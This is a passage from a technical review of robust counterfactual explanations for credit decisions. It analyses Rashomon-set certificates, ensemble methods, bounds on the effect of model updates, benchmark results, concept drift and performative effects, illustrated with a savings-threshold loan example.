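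If $\lambda$ is negligible, the squared weights sum to 1, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, then deleting 1% of the weights keeps the model in the set at least 90% of the time.

Adversarial weight perturbation searches for disagreement by adjusting the trained weights to push the prediction for one person's record towards each class in turn. It stops when the loss reaches the limit.

Hsu and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets, using networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. At the same loss tolerance, dropout mostly found more disagreement than reseeding, and weight perturbation found the most. On the bank marketing and mammography data, the reseeded models had an ambiguity close to zero, while the dropout models disagreed substantially. One likely reason reseeding finds less disagreement is that training is designed to minimize the loss, so retrained models end up well inside the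 set of nearly equally accurate models, while the models that disagree most are near its edge.

Dropout with random noise produced each model 29 to 306 times faster than retraining and more than 1,000 times faster than weight perturbation. But the models it produces stay close to the original network. Hsu and colleagues warn that dropout may find less disagreement than reseeding for very large networks, and they suggest retraining a few networks and applying dropout to each.

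### The worst model in an ellipsoid

Random search can't certify a counterfactual, but a formula for the least favourable model can. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2025), in *ElliCE*, derive one by extending the ridge ellipsoid to other losses. At the best parameters $\hat\theta$ the slope of the loss is zero, so for small changes the loss rises by about $\tfrac12(\theta - \hat\theta)^\top H (\theta - \hat\theta)$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The approximate Rashomon set is

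$$\hat{\mathcal{R}}_\varepsilon = \{\, \theta : \tfrac12 (\theta - \hat\theta)^\top H (\theta - \hat\theta) \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

A linear model's score at $x$ is $\theta^\top x$, and the task is to find its lowest value over this ellipsoid. Substituting $v = H^{1/2}(\theta - \hat\theta)$ turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ and the score into $\hat\theta^\top x + v^\top H^{-1/2}x$. The score is lowest when $v$ points directly away from $H^{-1/2}x$ and has the full length of the radius, which gives

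$$\min_{\theta \in \hat{\mathcal{R}}_\varepsilon} \theta^\top x = \hat\theta^\top x - \sqrt{2\varepsilon\, x^\top H^{-1} x}.$$

If this is at least the approval threshold, every model in the ellipsoid approves $x$.

For example, let $\hat\theta = (1, 0.5)$, $x = (2, 1)$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and let $H$ be diagonal with entries 10 and 2. The base model's score is $2 + 0.5 = 2.5$. Then $x^\top H^{-1}x = 4/10 + 1/2 = 0.9$, and the penalty is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.42$, so the worst score is about 2.08. The worst model has weights of about 0.91 and 0.26. The second weight falls 2.5 times as far as the first because the loss is less sensitive to the second weight, so the data determine it less precisely.

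A box with the same radius for every parameter does not account for this difference. It would need a radius of 0.32 to contain the whole ellipsoid, and the worst score inside the box would be 1.55. Much of the further drop in score comes from models that fit the data too badly to belong to the set.

The paper's main text gives $H$ as a sum over the training records, but $H$ must be an average, as it is in the paper's algorithm, because $\varepsilon$ refers to the average loss. With 5,000 records, using the sum would make the penalty about 70 times too small.

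The certificate covers the ellipsoid, which is the exact Rashomon set only if the loss is quadratic. For example, a logistic regression that has only an intercept and approves with probability 10% has a score of −2.20. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the ellipsoid includes scores from −3.69 to −0.71, but the true set includes scores from −4.08 to −0.93, so the least favourable model in the true set is outside the ellipsoid. The mismatch shrinks as $\varepsilon$ gets smaller, and a lender can allow for it by certifying with a somewhat larger $\varepsilon$ than it needs.

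ElliCE then searches for the nearest point whose worst score reaches the threshold. For linear models, this problem is convex and has a single solution, and a small change to the applicant's file moves the counterfactual by no more than the size of that change. A larger $\varepsilon$ moves the counterfactual farther from the applicant's file. A second version returns the nearest training record that passes, which keeps the advice realistic.

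For neural networks, Turbal and colleagues vary only the last layer. They treat the output of the earlier layers as the features and apply the same formula to the final weights. The certificate covers every set of final weights in the ellipsoid but no change to the earlier layers, so it almost certainly doesn't cover a network retrained from a new seed. Turbal and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of networks describes local multiplicity. As with the methods that certify a box around the parameters, experiments are needed to show any protection against a full retraining.

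### Three ways to test the same advice

Turbal and colleagues tested their counterfactuals on networks obtained by reseeding, dropout and adversarial weight perturbation, all with a training loss within 10% of the base model's. A counterfactual counted as robust only if every test model assigned it the desired class. They tuned each method separately for each kind of test, so the counterfactuals' distances differ between tests.

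The table shows their results on the FICO data, a version of HELOC, for methods that return training records. T-Rex scores how stable the base model's output is around a point, and the interval method certifies a box around that model's parameters. Each cell gives the robust share, then the straight-line distance.

| Method | New seeds | Dropout | Weight perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElliCE | 1.00 at 3.53 | 1.00 at 4.91 | 1.00 at 5.06 |
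| Interval method | 1.00 at 4.00 | 1.00 at 5.67 | 0.96 at 5.70 |
| T-Rex | 0.83 at 3.12 | 0.01 at 3.07 | 0.00 at 2.77 |

T-Rex's low scores exaggerate its failure, because the test requires a counterfactual to be valid under every test model, and one that fails can still be valid under most of them. T-Rex's counterfactuals were also much closer to people's original data than ElliCE's were. On German Credit, where the two methods' counterfactuals were about equally far from the original data, T-Rex scored at least 0.97 on every test.

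ElliCE doesn't always succeed either. On COMPAS it scored 1.00 with new seeds, 0.81 with dropout and 0.43 with weight perturbation. Adding a larger constant to the diagonal of $H$, which makes the ellipsoid rounder, raised the last two scores to nearly 1.00 but slightly increased the distance. On that dataset, the curvature of the last layer was evidently a poor guide to how the whole network could vary.

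The first row of the table also shows that protection against the wider set requires more distant counterfactuals. ElliCE's counterfactuals remained valid for every reseeded network at a distance of 3.53, but they needed about 40% more distance to remain valid for the dropout and perturbed networks. Turbal and colleagues explain that reseeded models are often a smaller and less varied part of the Rashomon set. If the lender's next update is an ordinary retraining, the applicant makes the additional effort to satisfy models that the lender would never deploy.

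### A short list of networks

A lender that has narrowed its choice to a few trained networks doesn't need to approximate anything. Leofante, Botoeva and Rajani (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations and Model Multiplicity*, combine the networks into one, called a product network. It feeds the same input to all $n$ networks side by side, and a few further layers combine their answers. If $g_j$ is the amount by which network $j$ favours refusal over approval, or zero if it doesn't, the combined output is

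$$v = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max(0,\, 1 - g_j).$$

If no network favours refusal, every $g_j$ is zero and so is $v$, but $v$ is positive if even one network does. Additional outputs rule out ties. Finding a counterfactual that all the networks accept thus becomes a problem about one network, which existing verification tools can solve.

Leofante and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a counterfactual exists within a given distance is NP-complete. A proposed counterfactual is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. The problem is already NP-complete for a single network, and adding models doesn't move it into a harder class because the product network grows only in proportion to the number of models. The result also holds for mixtures of architectures, provided that every model is piecewise linear. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual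 and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) adds that the problem is NP-hard for an ensemble of networks when the counterfactual must also withstand changes to their parameters, in the sense that Marzari and colleagues define.

The computation is manageable for small networks. For networks with two hidden layers of ten units each, an ordinary desktop computer took about 12 seconds to find the nearest counterfactual that was valid for 50 networks. On German Credit with five networks, the average distance was 0.36, about the same as the 0.38 for a standard method with one network. On a diabetes dataset, it was 1.09, compared with 0.77 for the standard method.

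The guarantee is exact, but it covers only the listed networks. The nearest point that they all assign to the desired class lies on the decision boundary of at least one of them, so an unlisted network can easily classify it differently.

### The set and the next model

A certificate over the Rashomon set can still support a forecast. If every model in the set accepts $x'$, the advice can fail only when the update falls outside the set, so

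$$R(x') \ge \Pr_{M' \sim \mathcal{M}}[\,M' \in \mathcal{R}_\varepsilon\,].$$

The lender can estimate the right-hand side by fixing $\varepsilon$, retraining its model in the ways it expects to, and counting how many of the resulting models belong to the set. If 29 out of 29 do, the probability is at least 0.9 with 95% confidence. The count doesn't involve any counterfactual, so selecting one that happens to remain valid for these models can't inflate the estimate. The bound also applies jointly, so with probability at least 0.9, every certified counterfactual the lender has issued will remain valid under the next model. With ElliCE, the lender must count how many retrained models fall inside the ellipsoid. That works for linear models but not for networks, because full retraining changes the earlier layers.

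The same idea helps to choose $\varepsilon$. Suppose a logistic regression with $d$ parameters describes the population correctly, and the lender replaces all $n$ training records with new ones from that population. Standard large-sample theory implies that the new model's loss on the old records exceeds the minimum by about $d/n$ on average. With 21 parameters and 5,700 records, roughly the size of the FICO problem, the average excess is about 0.0037, and 95% of updates stay below about 0.006. If the base model's loss were 0.6, a tolerance of 10% would be 0.06. That is ten times the tolerance needed to cover 95% of these updates, and it would make ElliCE's penalty about three times as large.

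The set is so much wider because it includes any model that fits well enough, however it is built. For one person in the COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues found a classifier with the same 32.7% training error as the base model that reversed her prediction and changed almost no others. Such a model is good evidence that the data don't determine her prediction, which matters if she wants to contest the decision. But it's weak evidence about the next model deployed, because ordinary training doesn't search for a model that reverses her prediction.

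The set can also be too narrow to include a lender's next model. If the lender switches from logistic regression to boosted trees, the new model is outside the model class. If the lender selects a model by how well it ranks applicants, that model's loss may be outside the tolerance. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) found that ambiguity and discrepancy vary considerably depending on whether loss, ranking quality or calibration defines a good model.

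A change in the data can have the same effect. Jiang and colleagues note that work on multiplicity does not assume any shift in the data. Turbal and colleagues did train their test models on a different part of each dataset, and ElliCE performed as well as the other methods or better. But both parts came from the same source, so the experiment tested new records rather than a new population.

In the loan example, suppose again that the savings threshold is an average over past records, fitted by squared error, with savings in thousands of pounds. Moving the threshold by $t$ raises the loss on the old records by $t^2$. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore covers every threshold up to £5,100, and a counterfactual of £5,100 is valid over the whole Rashomon set. When the new repayment records raise the threshold to £5,200, the new model's loss on the old records is 0.04 above the minimum, so it is outside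 the set, and her application fails with savings of £5,100. More data of the old kind would not have helped, because the excess loss depends on how far the threshold moves, not on the number of records.

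## When the real update falls outside the ensemble

A lender may build its ensemble from bootstrap samples and then switch to a new architecture, or a recession may change which borrowers repay. The mathematical bounds on how much of the measured agreement must carry over to such an update are loose, so most of the evidence comes from experiments.

### How far robustness can fall

Let $P$ be the distribution that produced the ensemble and $Q$ the distribution of real updates. Write $R_P$ and $R_Q$ for a counterfactual's robustness under each. Then

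$$R_Q(x') \ge R_P(x') - \mathrm{TV}(P,Q), \qquad \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event $A$ under $P$ and $Q$. One such event is that the next model approves $x'$, so the two robustness figures can't differ by more than TV. They can differ by exactly TV, because the models that are more common under $Q$ may be the ones that reject $x'$.

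Suppose 95% of the models from $P$, the ensemble's source, accept a counterfactual, but there is a 20% chance that the lender will make an unforeseen update. If the other 80% of updates follow $P$, robustness ranges from $0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.76$, if every unforeseen model rejects the counterfactual, to $0.76 + 0.2 = 0.96$, if every one accepts it.

Even if every model from the ensemble's source accepted the counterfactual, the guarantee would be only 0.80. To guarantee 0.90 with 95% agreement, the lender would have to keep the chance of an unforeseen update at about 5% or less.

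TV is much less useful for comparing two kinds of retraining. A network with three layers is never the same model as one with five, so an ensemble of the first kind has a TV of 1 from updates of the second kind, and the bound allows robustness to fall to zero. In practice, TV is also close to 1 between models retrained with new seeds and models retrained on bootstrap samples, because the two almost never produce identical weights. But the applicant only needs the models to make the same decision about her, and very different models often do. To measure how often, the lender would need models from $Q$, which it does not have.

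### A bound based on the size of the update

In *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, Duell and Fan limit the size of the update instead. Their method, PSCE, searches for a counterfactual whose predicted probability has a mean of at least $1-\delta$ and a small variance under the posterior distribution of the weights.

When new records arrive, the posterior changes from $p_1$ to $p_2$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures the change as the average of $\log(p_2/p_1)$ over weights drawn from $p_2$. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, states that TV is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Duell and Fan use it to prove that the new mean probability satisfies

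$$\bar p_2(x') \ge 1 - \delta - 2\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}.$$

If the lender knows the old mean probability, it can use that value in place of $1-\delta$. In one test on breast cancer data, Duell and Fan trained a network on 95% of the records and then updated it with another 1%. The counterfactual's mean probability was 0.9977 before the update, and the KL was 0.00033. The bound was therefore $0.9977 - 0.0257 = 0.9720$, and the actual mean probability after the update was 0.9981. The bound also held for the four further updates in their table.

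With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound falls below one half once the KL exceeds 0.10125, so it no longer shows that the counterfactual keeps the desired class. The factor of 2 in the formula is unnecessary, because the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 can't change by more than the TV distance. Without that factor, the KL limit would be 0.405.

Ordinary updates easily exceed both limits. Suppose a model has $d$ weights that the data determine well, and the lender adds $m$ records to $n$ old ones from the same population. In large samples the expected divergence is about

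$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}] \approx \frac{d}{2}\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{m}{n}\right).$$

With 10% more records, each weight adds about 0.048 to the expected KL, so a model with three weights exceeds 0.10125. A logistic regression on HELOC's 23 features has 24 weights, including the intercept, and an expected KL of 1.14. The bound would be useless for that model even without the extra factor of 2.

The updates in the experiment were far smaller. Duell and Fan changed only the network's final layer, with a learning rate of 0.00001, and the KL never exceeded 0.0005. By the formula above, a full Bayesian update of a single weight would produce an average KL about ten times as large. They acknowledge that the bound is meaningful only when the learning rate is small. Their corresponding bound on the variance is weaker still. If the variance starts at 0.01 and the KL passes 0.0032, the bound exceeds 0.25,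 the largest variance any probability can have.

The bound is also of limited use because the lender can compute the KL only after it has the new model, when it can simply run the counterfactual through that model. The bound would help a lender that committed in advance to a maximum KL for its updates, but such a lender could rarely retrain from scratch.

### Ensembles tested on other kinds of retraining

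Stępka and colleagues tested BetaRCE with ensembles that varied one thing and updates that varied another. They set a target of 0.9 and averaged the results over four datasets. The base counterfactuals came from either Growing Spheres or DiCE, which generates several varied counterfactuals for each person.

| Base method | What varied in the ensemble | New architectures | New bootstrap samples | New seeds |
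|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | Architecture | 0.937 | 0.875 | 0.930 |
| DiCE | Bootstrap sample | 0.927 | 0.847 | 0.913 |
| DiCE | Seed | 0.929 | 0.805 | 0.918 |
| Growing Spheres | Architecture | 0.913 | 0.865 | 0.923 |
| Growing Spheres | Bootstrap sample | 0.939 | 0.877 | 0.909 |
| Growing Spheres | Seed | 0.927 | 0.866 | 0.890 |

If a lender used DiCE with a seed ensemble, its counterfactuals would remain valid for 91.8% of new seeds. If its next update came from resampled data, they would remain valid only 80.5% of the time, so the failure rate would more than double, from 8.2% to 19.5%. The relevant drop for the lender is this 11-point difference between its test results and the actual outcome. Stępka and colleagues report a drop of up to 4 percentage points for updates of this kind, but that figure seems to compare the seed ensemble with a bootstrap ensemble, which itself reached only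 84.7% on new bootstrap samples.

Yet missing the 0.9 target depended more on the type of update than on whether the ensemble matched it. All six results on bootstrap samples fell short, whichever ensemble guided the search. Three of the six matched combinations fell short, compared with four of the twelve mismatched ones. With DiCE, counterfactuals from the architecture ensemble even survived bootstrap retraining better than those from the bootstrap ensemble. This may be because they were further from people's original data, but the table gives no distances.

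Counterfactuals built with a bootstrap ensemble, however, met the target on new seeds and new architectures with both base methods. If a lender doesn't know which kind of update to expect, it seems sensible to base the ensemble on the kind that changes its model most.

### The same counterfactuals under eight kinds of change

The benchmark by Kostrzewa and Zięba tests this idea more widely. Studies of robust counterfactuals usually use their own test models, often the kind the method was designed for, so scores from different studies aren't comparable. Kostrzewa and Zięba generated one counterfactual per person with each method and checked them all against the same changed models.

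The experiments used four datasets: Breast Cancer, Diabetes, Wine Quality and HELOC. Each dataset had five base networks with two hidden layers of 32 units. Each base network had 25 changed models in each of eight change families, for a total of 200 per base network and 1,000 per dataset. No method had access to the changed models during search or tuning. Each method received 3,093 requests for a counterfactual.

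The families differ considerably in how many ordinary test predictions they change.

| Change family | Predictions that flip |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 4.92% |
| Architecture | 4.69% |
| New starting weights | 4.57% |
| Revised labels | 3.69% |
| Training settings | 3.10% |
| Added data | 2.18% |
| Deleted data | 1.87% |
| Small random parameter changes | 0.95% |

The added-data family is mild because the reserved pool is only a fifth the size of the training set, so these updates add 5% to 20% more records. In the earlier calculation, where the threshold is an average, additions of that size move the threshold 0.22 to 0.41 times as far as a bootstrap sample does. Here, added data flipped 0.44 times as many predictions as bootstrap sampling did.

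The next table shows robustness averaged over all eight families for two of the datasets. Distance is the average change per feature, relative to how much that feature typically varies. RBR models the data near the decision boundary with bell-shaped distributions and protects against unfavourable changes in them.

| Method | Breast Cancer: robustness | Distance | HELOC: robustness | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
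| Wachter and colleagues | 67.8% | 1.16 | 52.1% | 0.44 |
| Nearest suitable training record | 94.8% | 1.55 | 83.1% | 0.86 |
| APΔS | 58.5% | 0.69 | 94.7% | 0.36 |
| RBR | 77.1% | 1.10 | 66.8% | 0.49 |
| ROAR | 94.9% | 1.23 | 92.7% | 0.48 |
| BetaRCE | 97.0% | 1.86 | 97.8% | 0.92 |
| RNCE | 98.5% | 1.57 | 99.2% | 0.95 |
| RobX, balanced setting | 99.9% | 1.92 | 100.0% | 0.96 |
| RobX, strict setting | 100.0% | 2.62 | 100.0% | 1.37 |

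BetaRCE used 32 bootstrap models that all had the base network's starting weights. Its counterfactuals still stayed above 91% in every family on every dataset, including the families with new starting weights and new architectures. This supports building the ensemble from the most disruptive kind of change, although the most disruptive of these eight may be mild compared with the change a lender eventually makes.

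BetaRCE also did better here than in its own paper, where its robustness to bootstrap retraining on HELOC was 0.880. One likely reason is that the benchmark's networks were trained on about three times as many HELOC records, which makes retrained models more alike. A lender therefore can't assume that 91% will hold for its own data.

The ensemble is quick to use once the lender has trained it. Excluding training time, BetaRCE took an average of 0.02 seconds per request, compared with 3.9 seconds for APΔS.

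### Certificates that do not cover retraining

APΔS certifies counterfactuals against random parameter changes. On Breast Cancer, its counterfactuals stayed valid for 94% of models changed this way, but for only 16% of models with new architectures and 11% of networks with new starting weights. A separate check on fresh random changes had certified 85.9% of the requested counterfactuals on that dataset. The certificates may all have been correct, since they cover only random parameter changes, the kind that flips the fewest predictions.

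The size of the certified box probably explains much of the difference between datasets. Kostrzewa and Zięba set its radius by briefly training each base network further on the reserved records, repeating this ten times and taking the largest movement of any parameter. Their optimiser moves a parameter by at most roughly 0.001 per step. The Breast Cancer pool has 57 records, which make eight steps in batches of eight, and the radius was just under 0.008. HELOC's 829 records make 104 steps and gave a radius of nearly 0.05. The radius therefore depended heavily on how many records were available, and much less on how strongly a full retraining would move the decision boundary.

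Kostrzewa and Zięba also tried to fix this on two datasets by measuring the radius on ten bootstrap models with independent starting weights. The resulting radii were 0.62 to 0.71 for Breast Cancer and 0.89 to 0.96 for Diabetes, roughly 80 to 100 times the original values. APΔS then found no counterfactual for any of the five people they tried with each of three base networks. They describe this as a small diagnostic, but the method failed for a general reason. A box large enough to contain independently trained networks also contains many networks that make useless predictions.

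On HELOC, however, APΔS stayed closer to people's original files than the method of Wachter and colleagues and was far more robust. It was also less than half as far from those files as BetaRCE, though its average robustness was about three points lower. Some applicants might prefer that trade. But that average weights all eight families equally, including the one that APΔS certifies.

RNCE had an even smaller radius, 0.005, but its robustness was at least 95% in every family. Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute this to their particular ways of retraining, not to the certificate. RNCE also tends to select training records well inside the approved region. On HELOC, the records it selected were only 10% further away than the nearest suitable ones, but robustness rose from 83.1% to 99.2%.

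RobX never fell below 99.4%, although it uses no retrained models. On HELOC, the strict setting required changes 43% larger than the balanced setting did, with no visible gain in robustness. Both settings were near 100%, so the test couldn't separate them, and the strict one might still prove more robust under a harsher kind of update.

These robustness figures exclude requests for which a method found no counterfactual valid under the base model. APΔS timed out after 30 seconds on 9.6% of the Breast Cancer requests, and counting those requests lowers its robustness from 58.5% to 53.1%. On Wine Quality, only 72.8% of ROAR's counterfactuals were valid under the base model. Those had a robustness of 93.1%, but over all requests the figure was 67.8%, well below the 82.0% for the nearest suitable training record.

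Kostrzewa and Zięba tested only neural networks, so their benchmark does not cover a switch to boosted trees. It also does not cover an update that combines new weights, new data and new settings. The most important omission is a change in the population. All the added records came from the same source as the training data, and the revised labels changed at random. The tests of CROCE and ElliCE did not include such a change either.

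### When the population changes

Suppose the savings threshold starts at £5,000 and rises by £200 every year because repayment is getting worse. Advice to save £5,050 then stays valid for three months, and advice to save £6,000 stays valid for five years. At each point, an ensemble trained today gives the same votes whether the threshold is about to rise, fall or stay the same, because none of its models was trained on next year's records.

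Concept drift is a change in the data distribution over time. Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, studied it with three artificial data streams whose decision boundaries move gradually. They trained a model on 1,000 records, generated counterfactuals, and updated the model continually as another 2,000 records arrived. In their illustration, the boundary rotates, and after 1,700 new records a counterfactual that was valid at the start is no longer valid under the updated model. Counterfactuals from RobX, the most robust method in the benchmark, also lost validity.

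They propose repairing counterfactuals as the model changes. After every ten records, the method checks whether the current model still gives each counterfactual a probability of at least 0.6. If not, it moves the counterfactual a small step. One version queries the model at random nearby points to estimate which direction raises the probability, then steps that way. The other steps towards people the model has recently and correctly approved. Both versions also pull the counterfactual back towards the person's original file. At the end of the streams, more than 99% of the repaired counterfactuals were valid.

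This keeps the explanation up to date, but not the advice the applicant has already acted on. She starts saving towards £5,050, and each repair then raises her target. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar objection to recomputing recourse when a person returns. The new advice also takes time to follow, and the requirements may change again before the person has finished.

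De Toni and colleagues study a different problem that no ensemble of models can detect. Even if the lender never changes its model, the applicant's own file can change while she follows the advice. By the time she reaches £5,050 in savings, her income may have fallen. The file she submits then differs from the one in the original counterfactual, which every model might have approved.

They separate the two effects for a linear model with weights $\beta$. If there are $d$ features, and all weights and features lie between $-k$ and $k$, the expected change in her score between time $t$ and time $t+\tau$ is at most

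$$k\sqrt{d}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\,\|\beta_{t+\tau} - \beta_t\| + \mathbb{E}\,\|x'_{t+\tau} - x'_t\|\Big).$$

The first term is the change in the model, and the second is the change in her file after she acts on the advice. The theorem as printed omits the factor $k\sqrt{d}$ from the second term, but the bound requires it, and their corollary for steady trends includes it. The lender can learn only about the first term from an ensemble.

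Asking people to do more gives limited protection. De Toni and colleagues prove that for any fixed margin of safety, some trend will eventually make the recourse fail. This is unsurprising, since a trend can be arbitrarily steep, but it means that no fixed margin works without some assumption about the future.

In their main experiments, they fixed the classifier and added artificial trends and seasonal swings to three datasets, including one about loans. They compared methods that ignore time with T-SAR, which forecasts how a person's features will change. T-SAR samples possible future versions of those features and searches for an action that works for the least favourable one. Like the ensemble approach, it relies on a finite sample, but it samples one person's possible futures rather than models.

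For the loan data, the table shows the share of recourse that worked at each time step. The methods in the two non-causal columns treat the features as independent and use safety margins of different sizes.

| Time step | Non-causal, small margin | Non-causal, margin ten times as large | T-SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 60 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 70 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.72 |

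The larger margin barely helped. T-SAR did better because its advice usually included income, the feature with a trend, while the other methods left income out.

T-SAR carries a serious risk despite its average of 0.72. The standard deviation over ten runs was 0.41, close to the largest possible for a share with that average, so the recourse probably worked for nearly everyone in most runs and for almost no one in the rest. Its success also depends on an accurate forecast. On COMPAS, its validity fell from 1.00 to 0.78 by step 100 because the forecast underestimated the trend, while one of the methods that ignored time reached 0.87.

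The trends in these experiments are artificial. De Toni and colleagues explain that banks hold records of people who reapply, but researchers can rarely access them. ROAR's test on small-business loans did use real data from a different period, but it covers only one change, so we can't tell from it how long robustness lasts.

### When people follow the advice

Recourse can also cause the update that invalidates it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema et al., 2025) gives the example of a company that screens applicants for software engineering jobs. Its model has learned that good engineers tend to be active on GitHub, so the company advises rejected applicants to increase their activity there. Some use tools that generate activity automatically. Once enough applicants do this, activity no longer indicates skill, and the retrained model no longer uses it.

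König and colleagues show that the best possible model stays the same for files it already approves only if, among people with identical files, those who reached them by following advice are as likely to be qualified as everyone else. This condition can fail in two ways. The advice may tell people to change a sign of being qualified, such as GitHub activity, instead of a cause. Or the company may use such signs to decide who gets advice and what it recommends, so that the people who follow it aren't representative.

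The second problem can arise even when following the advice helps, as another of their examples shows. 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified, so the model approves them. Among applicants without a degree, it rejects only the unqualified ones, and the company advises them to get a degree. Only 18% of this group become qualified by doing so, because most of them lack the independence the job also requires. If one-fifth of the new training data comes from people who followed the advice, the share of degree holders who are qualified falls to 43%. The updated model then rejects all degree holders, including those who had a degree from the start.

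Counterfactuals are particularly vulnerable because people who follow them end up just inside the approval boundary. At £5,050 in savings, the lender's model gives a 52% probability of approval, which is also used here as the chance of repayment. Suppose applicants who follow the advice by borrowing the money from relatives repay only 30% of the time. If they make up more than 9% of applicants with about £5,050, the repayment rate at that level falls below one half, and an accurate new model will refuse everyone with that amount. At £6,000, where the model's probability is 88%, they would have to make up about two-thirds of applicants for this to happen. The 30% is invented, but the difference between 9% and two-thirds mostly reflects how close £5,050 is to the boundary.

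König and colleagues tested three kinds of recourse in five artificial settings and one based on real college admissions data. One-third of the data for the updated model came from people who had followed the advice. In the admissions setting, the acceptance rate of those people fell by nearly 80% after the update for both standard counterfactuals and causal recourse, which accounts for how features affect one another but still aims only to change the prediction. Acceptance rates did not change in any of the six settings for recourse that recommends only actions likely to make the person qualified.

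These are close to worst cases. The researchers made signs easier to change than causes, so the first two methods always recommended changing signs, and everyone followed the advice. The safer method also requires causal knowledge that lenders rarely have, and following its advice may take more effort. Still, bootstrap samples and new seeds would not reveal the problem, because today's records include nobody who has acted on the advice.

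A lender could simulate such people by changing refused applicants' files to match their counterfactuals, assigning assumed repayment outcomes, and adding models retrained on this data to the ensemble. The result depends almost entirely on the assumed repayment rate, which can't be estimated from old records. The lender could estimate it by first giving the advice to a small group, lending to those who follow it, and tracking how many repay.
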